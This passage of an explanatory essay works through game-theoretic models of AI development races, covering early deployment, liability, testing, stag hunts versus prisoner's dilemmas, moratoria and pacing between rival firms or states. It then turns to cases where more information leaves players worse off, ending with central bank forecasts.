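| A firm's expected profit | λ = 0.55, β = 0.95 | λ = 0.63, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Both deploy early | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| Neither deploys early | 0.198 | 0.047 |
| Only this firm deploys early | 0.238 | 0.018 |
| Only its rival deploys early | 0.113 | 0.093 |

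In the first example, each firm would earn 0.198 if both waited. But a firm whose rival waits can raise its profit to 0.238 by deploying, and a firm whose rival deploys can raise its profit from 0.113 to 0.175 by deploying too. Both therefore deploy early and earn 0.175 each.

In the second example, the test misses a quarter of unsafe systems, so finding out by deployment is worth more. The firms would earn 0.110 in total if at least one deployed early, compared with 0.094 if both waited. But a firm that deployed early alone would earn only 0.018 and its rival 0.093, so each waits for the other to go first and neither deploys early.

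This delay is "insufficient" only from the firms' point of view, because an unsafe system may do more harm than the liability covers. In the second example, society is better off with both firms waiting if that harm exceeds about 1.04 times the total benefit of a safe system per period (profit plus the gain to consumers). Choi and colleagues prove that early deployment is always worse for society when the two periods count equally and the harm is large enough. When the risk is catastrophic, firms that seem too slow to maximize their own profits may therefore be doing what is best for everyone else.

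### How risk, correlation and testing change the outcome

As the probability of an unsafe system rises, the distortion that can occur changes. With L = 1 and k = 0.75, both firms deploy early if λ is below 0.5, which also maximises their combined profit. Between 0.5 and 0.6 a race to the bottom can occur, and between 0.6 and about 0.73 insufficient entry can. Above that, neither firm deploys early, and neither should. Within each range, the distortion occurs only for some values of β and ρ. (Premature deployment can also occur more widely as one of several equilibria.)

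The order makes sense because a head start is valuable only if the system turns out to be safe. As the risk grows, the head start is worth less and the expected liability is larger. The main remaining reason to deploy early is to learn whether the system is safe, and a rival can often learn that without deploying early itself. The boundary is 0.5 because the liability is set equal to the profit. If the liability were nine times the profit, the boundary would be 0.1.

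Correlation encourages a race because a head start matters only if the rival is also in the market later. If the systems fail independently, a firm with a safe system may get the whole market anyway because its rival's system has failed. Suppose the test is perfect and λ = 0.55. Deploying early then lowers a lone pioneer's first-period payoff by 0.10. The head start is worth a quarter of the market when both systems are safe. Both are safe 20 percent of the time if the systems are independent, for a gain of about 0.05, and 45 percent of the time if they are perfectly correlated, for a gain of about 0.11. A firm whose rival is waiting therefore wants to deploy early only in the correlated case.

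Choi and colleagues think AI developers are closer to the correlated case, since they build their systems in similar ways. But correlation also makes a rival's experience more informative, so correlation generally makes insufficient entry more likely when risk is higher. Even with independent systems, a firm may wait, hoping its rival will fail and leave it the market.

Better tests can first create a race and then end it. At λ = 0.58 and perfect correlation, the two firms together earn the most by deploying early if the test detects fewer than 85 percent of unsafe systems. Between 85 and 90 percent, they would earn more together by waiting to test, but each firm still gains by deploying before the other. Above 90 percent, a firm will wait if its rival does. At λ = 0.55, even a perfect test does not end the race, because the head start is worth more to a firm than the test.

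### When a disaster hits both players

In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that waits does not suffer if its rival's system fails. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the opposite assumption for a race to AGI. The first player to deploy pays a cost I and gets a system worth V with probability π. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the follower gets a share S of the value, the payoffs are

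Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. For S below one half, leading is better when V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But leading has a positive payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). In between lies what Tan calls the suicide region:

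I/((1 − 2S)π) < V < (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

In this region, going first has a negative expected value but losing to a rival is worse, as it is for firms above the critical number in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. With S = 0, π = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 200, the region runs from V = 12.5 to V = 62.5. At V = 40, the leader expects −18 and the follower −40, while both would get 0 if neither deployed. Doubling D changes these payoffs to −58 and −80, so leading is still better than following by 22. It also raises the region's upper limit to V = 112.5.

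The cancellation is exact only if both players are equally likely to cause a disaster. If each believes its own chance of success is 0.8 and its rival's is 0.7, a D of 200 adds 20 to the advantage of leading. That is more than the cost I, so each would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. But a player that believes its rival is safer has more reason to wait as D grows.

Tan also assumes that if one player holds back, the other will deploy with the same chance of disaster. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, firms that immediately see each other's decisions stop sooner when the technology is more dangerous. A firm knows that if it stops, its rival will too, so its restraint reduces the danger. They stop no later than when the hazard rate equals the percentage gain in profit from going further. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, doubling the hazard rate moves this latest stopping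 date from 3.5 to 1.7. The effect of greater danger therefore depends on whether a player expects its restraint to change what its rival does.

### What liability, testing and delay rules do

In the model of Choi and colleagues, raising the liability discourages early deployment. In the race example above, raising it from 1 to 1.25 makes waiting the better choice whatever the rival does. In the example of insufficient entry, the same increase does not change behaviour because both firms are already waiting. Cutting the liability to 0.93 would lead one of them to deploy, but that helps society only if the harm not covered by liability is small.

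In Tan's model, liability works only if the leader alone bears it, since a cost that both players bear cancels out. A liability of 2D, twice the cost of a global catastrophe, would delay deployment until the players' combined payoff was positive, which happens at V = 112.5 in the example. Nobody could pay that much, or collect it after a catastrophe. Tan therefore suggests that developers post collateral in advance and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate, and argues that even a smaller sum would help. Giving the follower 44 percent of the prize would also raise the deployment threshold to 112.5.

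In the model of Choi and colleagues, testing takes up the whole first period, so requiring firms to test before release prevents a race even where a perfect voluntary test would not. Improving the test has a different effect. In the example of insufficient entry, both firms still wait when the detection rate rises from 75 to 80 percent, but waiting becomes the more profitable choice for the pair. In Tan's model, safety work that raises π from 0.8 to 0.9 shrinks the suicide region to between 11.1 and 33.3. A test that only reveals a danger achieves much less. If it showed that π was 0.5, a player at V = 40 would still deploy, preferring a payoff of −90 to one of −100.

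A ban on deployment in the first period would raise each firm's profit from 0.175 to 0.198 in the race example and have no effect in the other example. Where early deployment is worthwhile, the ban would lower profits. For example, each firm's profit would fall from 0.175 to 0.105 with λ = 0.55 and a test that detects only 75 percent of unsafe systems. In Tan's suicide region, a delay avoids an expected loss for each player if it binds both, but lets one player go first if it binds only the other.

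Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that a mandatory waiting period can lead firms to release worse models. In this preemption game, models improve with development time, and the first firm to release gets most of the market. Qi concludes that if firms cannot change their models during the waiting period, they will submit them earlier to keep the original release date. The model's payoffs do not support this conclusion, because the waiting period reduces the leader's and the follower's profits by the same percentage and so gives firms no reason to submit earlier. They release the same models later, which is useful only if reviewers find faults or other people use the time to prepare.

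Qi expects a waiting period to improve quality if firms can keep working during it. But under Qi's payoffs, firms would submit earlier and still release on the original date, so a short waiting period would have no effect. Only a period longer than the original development time would force firms to release better AI models. A minimum quality standard is more reliable in Qi's analysis because it acts on quality directly, if the regulator can measure quality.

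A rule that delays deployment could also weaken an agreement between rivals to develop at the same pace, if it keeps finished systems hidden for longer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that cheating is more tempting when a firm's new capabilities take longer to become visible, because the cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### How to tell which regime applies

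The choice between these models depends first on who suffers when a system fails. If the damage is limited and the developer can withdraw the system, rivals can learn from the failure, and Choi and colleagues' model is a reasonable guide. If the damage is global and irreversible, a firm gains nothing by letting a rival deploy first, and the value of restraint depends on whether rivals would hold back in response.

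Some parameters in Choi and colleagues' model are observable in principle. The market shares of late entrants with comparable products indicate the size of the first-mover advantage, and flaws that recur across different companies' systems indicate correlation. The probability that a system is unsafe is much harder to estimate, and small differences in it can change the model's conclusion. For example, with perfect correlation, L = 1, k = 0.75 and a test that detects 95 percent of unsafe systems, waiting is better for the pair but not for either firm alone only when λ is between 0.526 and 0.568. The detection rate is also uncertain, because an unsafe system that passes the test looks like a safe one until it fails.

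Firms' behaviour can also indicate which game they are in. In a preemption game, news of a rival's coming release should make a firm bring forward its own. In a waiting game, firms would be expected to hold back finished systems until a rival's has been in use for a while, and to wait longer if that system fails.

Release dates alone are weak evidence of whether firms are rushing to release first or waiting to follow. Qi treats the major model releases by xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between November 12 and 24, 2025 as confirmation of preemption. But firms that waited for a pioneer and then followed quickly would also release close together. Qi's own payoffs predict a wide gap between releases. In the paper's numerical example, the first firm releases at time 0.38, and the second does best to keep improving its model until 2.40. Distinguishing preemption from waiting would require internal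 records of when each system was ready and why its developer chose its release date.

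## Can rivals coordinate on safety? Games with more than one equilibrium

Stafford et al. and Polborn each describe the safest equilibrium of a game that also has worse ones. Whether rivals reach that equilibrium depends on what a player gets by racing alone and on what each expects the other to do.

### One game with three values of temptation

Suppose two players each choose either to be safe or to race. The payoff to one of them is:

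| | Rival is safe | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player is safe | 4 | 0 |
| Player races | T | 2 |

Mutual racing is an equilibrium whatever T is, because a player whose rival races gets 2 by racing and 0 by being safe. Mutual safety is an equilibrium only if T is no more than 4. Let q be the probability that the rival will be safe. Being safe then has an expected payoff of 4q, and racing has one of Tq + 2(1 − q). For T below 4, being safe is better when

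q > 2/(6 − T).

At T = 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing whatever the rival does, even though both get 4 if they are safe and only 2 if they race. Trust does not help, because a player certain that its rival will be safe still gains by racing. A treaty therefore has to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 1 for racing while the rival is safe.

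At T = 3, the game is a stag hunt, named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A treaty no longer needs a penalty, because neither player wants to break it while the other complies. But a player should comply only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will, so the treaty has to provide that assurance.

At T = 1, 40 percent confidence that the rival will choose safety is enough, so a public commitment might suffice. T could be this low if, for instance, a safe rival would impose sanctions on a lone racer. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, and players who firmly expect each other to race will stay in it.

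A player with no idea what its rival will do might treat the rival's two actions as equally likely. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that includes the player's best choice under that assumption. In this game, racing is risk dominant when T is above 2, and safety is risk dominant when T is below 2.

Verification can help in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Suppose a safe player detects a racing rival in time with probability d and then races too. In the prisoner's dilemma (T = 5), cheating on a safe rival is then worth 5 − 3d, so mutual safety becomes an equilibrium once d is above 1/3 and risk dominant once d is above 3/5. In the stag hunt (T = 3), mutual safety was already an equilibrium, and it becomes risk dominant once d is above 1/3. Verification helps partly by protecting the player who complies, whose payoff against a cheat rises from 0 to 2d.

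### How players might settle on an equilibrium

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Their theory gave priority over risk dominance to an equilibrium with a higher payoff for every player, so it would select mutual safety even at T = 3. Harsanyi later dropped that priority, and his revised theory makes the opposite prediction for the same stag hunt.

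In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme derived risk dominance from a small amount of uncertainty about the payoffs. Suppose each player sees a slightly inaccurate estimate of T. A player whose estimate is above 4 races whatever it expects of its rival. If its estimate is just below 4, there is about an even chance that the rival's estimate is higher, in which case the rival will probably race, so racing is better here too. The same reasoning then applies to a player with a slightly lower estimate, and so on down to T = 2. At T = 3 both players therefore race, however accurate their estimates are, as long as they are not perfect.

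Below T = 2, this argument would select safety only if it could start instead with a player who would be safe even against a racing rival. No value of T produces such a player, because a player who is safe alone gets 0 and one who races against a racing rival gets 2. Uncertainty about the danger could produce one, if joint racing might turn out to be worth less than 0. The outcome therefore depends on what the players are unsure about as well as how unsure they are.

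Evolutionary models replace careful reasoning with imitation. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy those who do better, with occasional random changes. Unsafe developers work s times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one, and two of the same kind each win half the time. If the prize is large compared with the profits along the way, each developer's payoff is proportional to:

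| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

This is the earlier game with different numbers. With s = 1.5 and p below 33 percent, developers do better if all are unsafe. Between 33 and 67 percent they face a prisoner's dilemma, and above 67 percent they face a stag hunt. But imitation favours the risk-dominant action, so unsafe development remains the usual outcome until p reaches 78 percent.

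Regulation that enforces safety helps the developers when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent they mostly choose safety without it, and below 33 percent it makes them worse off. In slower races, Han and colleagues also found conditions in which more risk-taking would raise average payoffs. These averages cover only the developers, so counting harm to anyone else would widen the range in which regulation is worthwhile. The experiment with human players described earlier used the same speed of 1.5, and people chose the unsafe action equally often at risks of 60 and 90 percent, which are on either side of the 78 percent boundary. That game also paid players in every round, so it was not an exact test, but the results don't support the idea that people settle on the risk-dominant action.

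### Beliefs about beliefs

A theorem by Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz (2007) limits how much confidence we can have in any selection theory. An action is rationalizable if a player could defend it as a best response to some belief about a rival who also reasons in this way. At T = 3, both actions are rationalizable. The theorem shows that an arbitrarily small change in the players' beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs, can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. It requires that each action be the best choice, whatever the rival does, in some conceivable version of the game.

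For example, suppose two governments both know that T = 3, and each knows that the other knows it. But the first believes that the second believes that the first considers safety best whatever happens. The first therefore expects the second to anticipate safety and choose it too, so the first chooses safety, since 4 is more than 3. If the mistaken belief were instead that the first government considers racing best whatever happens, the same reasoning would lead it to race. The mistake can occur at the tenth or hundredth level of beliefs about beliefs, where no intelligence agency could detect it, and still decide the outcome.

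Carlsson and van Damme's uncertainty is one small change to the players' beliefs, and other equally small changes select the other equilibrium. A forecast that rivals in a stag hunt will race because racing is risk dominant is therefore only as reliable as the evidence about what they believe about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma at T = 5, however, only racing is rationalizable, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt the prediction that rivals will race.

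The theorem may also exaggerate the practical problem, because even a large mistake counts as "small" if it occurs many levels up in the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that an equilibrium like mutual safety at T = 3 survives if the players are confident of the payoffs, confident that the others are confident, and so on at every level. Inspections whose results both governments receive together, and see each other receive, could create something close to this, which would make mutual safety possible without ruling out mutual racing.

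### Which game the AI race resembles

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms control treaty on AI would be very unstable because falling months behind could mean falling behind permanently. This is the argument for treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, replies that this argument omits the danger that racing poses to the racer itself.

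In the post's model, winning safely is worth W, a rival's safe win costs W, and disaster costs D. If nobody builds the technology, both sides get 0. Racing alone with a probability of disaster p is worth (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when

p > W/(W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once p is above 10 percent. The post concludes that an agreement would then need verification and assurance but, strictly speaking, no enforcement.

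This is correct if each side is sure that the other will hold back, but just above 10 percent a side would have to be almost certain. At 12 percent it would need to be 81 percent sure, and mutual restraint becomes risk dominant only at 18 percent. The post also notes that the harm from losing does not affect the 10 percent threshold. That harm does affect how sure a side needs to be, so Aschenbrenner's worry about falling behind still matters in a stag hunt. For example, if losing were three times as bad as winning is good, restraint would become risk dominant only at 25 percent.

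Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, find that either game is possible despite the title. In their model, the first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that follows a cautious baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x of arriving first, where x is below one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c when AGI arrives. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

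(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a coordination game if c is larger. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the left side is 2. Mutual caution is then an equilibrium once c is above 2, and risk dominant once c is above 4. Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large c is, because a country whose rival accelerates pays c anyway.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest repeatedly until AGI arrives. If each country must commit to one strategy, quick profits can undermine caution. Suppose accelerating against a cautious rival earns 0.5 more per round than mutual caution, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. Then c has to exceed 6.5 instead of 2. If the countries can observe each other and retaliate, a long race can instead support caution, provided that mutual caution earns more per round than mutual acceleration. Retaliation requires a way to detect cheating, which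 is one reason the report stresses verification.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. In Root's analysis, repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, and so does adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike. Adding existential risks that build up over time, however, could create the conditions for cooperation.

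Others see a coordination problem from the outset. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing would risk both war between great powers and loss of control over the AI, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong compare global AI competition to a stag hunt in which the benefits of cooperation include trade and the prevention of dangerous mistakes.

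Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that limits on development can be verified, reported and independently audited. Verification matters most if restraint is rational only when it is mutual, which is the view Wagman (2026) takes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would not require trust.

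The readings differ mainly on T, the payoff from racing alone. In all of them, mutual restraint could be better than a mutual race. People who see a prisoner's dilemma expect a lone racer to gain more from its lead than it loses through the added danger, while people who see a stag hunt expect it to lose more than it gains. The dispute is therefore partly about facts, such as how likely a disaster is and how long a lead would last, and partly about how governments weigh a disaster against a defeat.

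The other payoffs also affect how much trust cooperation needs. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that favour cooperation. In the game above, high trust is a high q. Shared upside raises the payoff of 4 from mutual safety, shared downside lowers the payoff of 2 from mutual racing, low exposure raises the payoff of 0 from being safe alone, and low advantage lowers T. At T = 3, changing any one of these payoffs by one point in the direction described reduces the confidence a player needs from two thirds to one half. A government that cannot make racing less profitable could still make cooperation easier by limiting what it would lose if it stayed safe while its rival raced.

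### When a moratorium serves both sides

The 2026 moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues allows an outcome in which a state pauses even though its rival is racing, because the danger depends only on how the winner behaved. A state that pauses may still win, and then there is no disaster. The RAND model excludes this outcome because both countries are harmed once either accelerates, even if the cautious one wins.

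Roussel and colleagues compare the cost of losing control, C, with two thresholds for each state. Above the first, the state pauses if its rival pauses. Above the second, it pauses even if its rival races. Let P be the probability that the state wins when both behave alike, W the advantage of winning, σ the uncertainty about the technology and s the safety level of a racing state. The thresholds are

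W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−b))/(1 − s) − 1 and sW(1 − P)(e^b − 1)/(1 − s) − 1,

where b = (1 − s)/σ measures how much racing improves the odds of winning. (In these two formulas, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity.) The higher a state's chance of winning, the lower both its thresholds are, because it has less to gain by hurrying.

With s = 0.85, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9 for states that are level. If one state has a lead of 0.2, it wins 88 percent of the time when both behave alike. It then pauses whatever its rival does once C is above 1.4, while the laggard joins a pause only when C is above 3.6. The equilibria are:

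| Cost of losing control, C | States level | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the four patterns Preemption (both race), Trust (either outcome is stable), Subversion (only the laggard races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). When the states are level, pausing becomes risk dominant within the Trust region at a cost C of about 2.9. When one state leads, the lowest cost at which both can agree to pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6, but at that cost they no longer have to trust each other. A diplomat would therefore need to know how far apart the states are to judge whether reassurance could help.

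The estimate of C that matters is each government's own, and Roussel and colleagues argue that these estimates are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the international summits on AI safety and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. This evidence shows that concern spread, but it does not quantify C or show that estimates of C rose faster than the perceived value of winning. Governments can also reverse policy, as President Trump did when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

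### Racing and pacing when rivals can respond

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would do this without government help.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster becomes possible once the capability of the more advanced of two firms exceeds a rising safety threshold. Each firm's capability grows at a speed it chooses between 0 and 1, while the threshold rises at a fixed speed g below 1. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. Each extra unit of capability raises a firm's own profit by α and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount, β.

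Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of playing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms follow the safety threshold when they are level. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader slows down to let it catch up if that is worthwhile.

If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, the results depend on two cutoffs:

- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and pacing for ever from a tie at the threshold is not.
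- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not.

If the hazard grows as the leader gets further above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing hazard.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the outcome when both firms race with the outcome when both pace. When both race, capabilities grow faster by 1 − g, which adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of both firms' profits but exposes them to the hazard λ. Below the cutoff, both firms prefer the race, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, though people outside the firms may still want them to slow down. The dilemma disappears because a rival can respond at once, so a firm that stops pacing never gets the equivalent of the temptation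 payoff, T = 5.

In the middle region, the firms are in a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. One firm is at the safety threshold with a small lead. It gets 0.345 per unit of its initial profit if it races, and 0.340 if it slows down and its rival catches up but keeps racing. If the rival instead joins it in pacing after catching up, the same formulas give 0.370. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the leader expects its rival to follow.

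Above the upper cutoff, the leader slows down even if it expects its rival to race for ever. The rival's progress costs the leader the same whether it races or slows down. By staying at the safety threshold, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids a hazard of λ, which is larger than (1 − g)α above this cutoff. It gains by waiting there for a while, even if it races again later, so racing in all circumstances cannot be an equilibrium. The argument requires one firm to be ahead, because if the firms are level and one keeps racing, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down.

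Greater danger thus makes restraint easier here, as it does in the moratorium model. Faster progress in safety and greater patience also make restraint easier, because the hazard may rise later in a race. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

Pacing does not always keep the firms safe, either. If capabilities start far enough above the safety threshold, even firms that follow the pacing strategy race for ever, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. In part of the middle region, both firms can earn more by taking turns to race ahead than by pacing, so the agreement that pays them best may not be the safest one. All these results assume that each firm can see the other's capabilities immediately.

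## How more information can leave players worse off

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms benefit from seeing each other's capabilities, but in some games every player would be better off if nobody could learn the facts.

### Why free information cannot hurt someone acting alone

Suppose a person wins $6 for correctly guessing whether a card is red or black, and nothing for a wrong guess. Guessing blindly wins $3 on average. A glimpse of the card that gives the right colour 60 percent of the time raises this to $3.60. No glimpse can lower the average below $3, because the person can ignore it and guess as before.

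In 1953, David Blackwell proved a theorem about when one source of information is better than another for a single decision-maker. One source is at least as useful as the other in every decision exactly when the other is a garbled copy of it, one that could be produced by adding random errors (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021, *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*). A person with the better source could always add those errors, so having it can't be a disadvantage.

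The argument assumes that acting as before still brings the same payoff. This can fail in a game, because other players may act differently if they know that someone is informed, and the old choice may then bring a lower payoff.

### A card game in which both players lose by looking

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel illustrate the problem with a game from *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003). Two players guess the colour of a card aloud, one after the other. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

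If neither player has seen the card, the second player gets $2 by copying the first and $3 on average by naming the other colour. The second player therefore names the other colour, and each expects $3. If both have seen the card, the second player names the true colour whatever the first says. That pays $2 instead of nothing if the first player was right, and $6 instead of $2 if the first player was wrong. The first player then does best to name the true colour too, so each gets $2, a third less than they would expect if neither had seen the card.

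The same reasoning gives the payoffs when only one player has seen the card:

| Who has seen the card | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Both, openly | $2 | $2 |
| Only the first, and the second knows | $2 | $2 |
| Only the first, secretly | $6 | $0 |
| Only the second | $1 | $4 |

Seeing the card gains the first player an extra $3 if the second player doesn't know about it, but costs the first player $1 if the second player knows and copies the guess. The first player can't avoid this loss by promising to ignore the card and guess at random, because if the second player believed the promise and named the other colour, the first player could break it and win $6.

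Both players will still look at the card if looking is free and visible. When neither has looked, the second player can gain $1 by looking. The first player's payoff then falls to $1, but the first player can raise it to $2 by looking too. They end up with $2 each, although both would have preferred that the card stay sealed.

### News that arrives before people have insured each other

Information can also harm players by making insurance impossible. Suppose one farmer will harvest 144 tonnes in a dry year and 16 in a wet one, and a neighbour will harvest the reverse. Dry and wet years are equally likely. Each farmer values a harvest at its square root, so an extra tonne matters less to a farmer who already has plenty.

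If the two farmers agree in advance to share equally, each gets 80 tonnes for certain, which is worth √80, or about 8.94. If a reliable forecast arrives before they agree, the farmer who is about to do well has no reason to share. Each farmer then faces an even chance of 144 or 16 tonnes, worth (12 + 4)/2 = 8 on average. A guaranteed 64 tonnes would be worth the same, so the early forecast leaves each farmer worse off by the equivalent of 16 tonnes.

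*The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) described this effect. A community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they had traded, after which the news would do no harm. If the news also helps people produce more, they must weigh that gain against the lost insurance. The two farmers would welcome an early forecast only if it let them raise every harvest by more than 25 percent.

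Hirshleifer also found that people may spend heavily on information that is useless to the group. In one example, identical people each have 100 units of corn now and a 60 percent chance of having 200 next year; otherwise they will have 80. They can trade claims to next year's corn but cannot grow more. Announcing next year's harvest to everyone is worth nothing, because it changes prices but not what anyone eats. But a person who learned it alone could sell claims that were about to become worthless and buy claims that would pay out. By Hirshleifer's figures, that advantage is worth as much to the person as nearly doubling their corn next year.

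People who disagree may even pay together for public information. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and produces knowledge about breeding worth $5. Several owners might still share the cost, because each is convinced their horse is the fastest and expects to win money from the others.

### Which games are safe from this problem

More information never hurts the player who receives it in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove this for a broad class of such games. Each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the rival does, even if the rival knows that the player is informed. More information also doesn't hurt players who all want the same thing, if they follow the best joint plan. The card game falls between these two cases, because the players compete for the $6 but both benefit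 from naming different colours.

Bassan and colleagues show that better information helps everyone if, with that information, one feasible outcome is at least as good for every player as any other. That outcome is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with poorer information gives any player more. The card game does not meet this condition because each player's favourite outcome is to win the $6 alone. Bassan and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any range of feasible payoffs in which no single outcome is best for everyone, they can construct a game where some player prefers an equilibrium with less information.

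Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to comparing equilibria of two different games, such as the $3 and $2 in the card game. He instead placed both situations inside one larger game and proved that, within it, if only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off.

In the card game, for example, suppose the second player thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the first has looked, and that a first player who hasn't looked tosses a coin. The second player then estimates that the first guess is right 55 percent of the time, and disagrees with it because disagreeing has an expected payoff of $2.70, compared with $2 for copying. A first player who has looked gets $6, and one who hasn't expects $3. If the second player instead thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the first has looked, the estimate rises to 80 percent. The second player then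 copies the guess, and the first player gets $2 whether or not they looked. For a given level of suspicion, looking never leaves the first player worse off than not looking, but a first player who hasn't looked can expect $1 less if the second player wrongly suspects that they have.

An outsider who holds the information can exploit these effects. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies a "maven" who knows something relevant to a game but doesn't play in it. The paper defines the set of outcomes that the maven can turn into the only equilibrium by choosing what to tell the players, and uses it to calculate the value of the maven's information. A maven who had seen the card could secretly sell its colour to the first player for up to $3. Alternatively, the two players together would gain by paying the maven up to $2 not to announce it.

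Olivier Gossner proved a related result in 2000 about private signals that players use to coordinate. Set A of signals supports every equilibrium outcome that set B supports, in every game, if and only if the players can recreate B from A without learning anything extra about each other's recreated signals. If they do learn something extra, that knowledge can give a player a reason to abandon an outcome that was stable without it.

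### Whether central banks should say less

Economists have debated harmful information mostly in connection with central banks, whose forecasts reach everyone in a market at once. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, found that a more accurate public forecast can make people worse off on average. Whether greater accuracy helps or hurts depends on how accurate the forecast is and how much people care about matching each other's actions.

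In their model, many people each choose a number. They want it to be close to both the true state of the economy, θ, and the numbers others choose. The weight on matching others is r, and the weight on matching θ is 1 − r. Everyone sees the same public signal, y, with precision α, and each person also sees a private signal, x, with precision β. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error.

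A person who cared only about θ would weight the two signals in proportion to α and β. But the public signal is a better guide to what others will choose, because they have seen it too. In equilibrium, each person therefore chooses

(αy + (1 − r)βx)/(α + (1 − r)β),

which gives the private signal less weight than its precision deserves.

Morris and Shin assume that matching others is a contest in which some people gain what others lose, so it cancels out of total welfare. What remains is the average squared distance between people's choices and θ, which is

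(α + (1 − r)²β)/(α + (1 − r)β)².

Differentiating with respect to α shows that this loss grows as the public signal becomes more precise if

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r).

The right side equals −2r² + 3r − 1. Its slope, 3 − 4r, is zero at r = 3/4, where the right side reaches its maximum of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. At that value of r, and with β set to 1, the losses are:

| Precision of the public signal, α | Loss in equilibrium | Loss if people weighted signals by precision |
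|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

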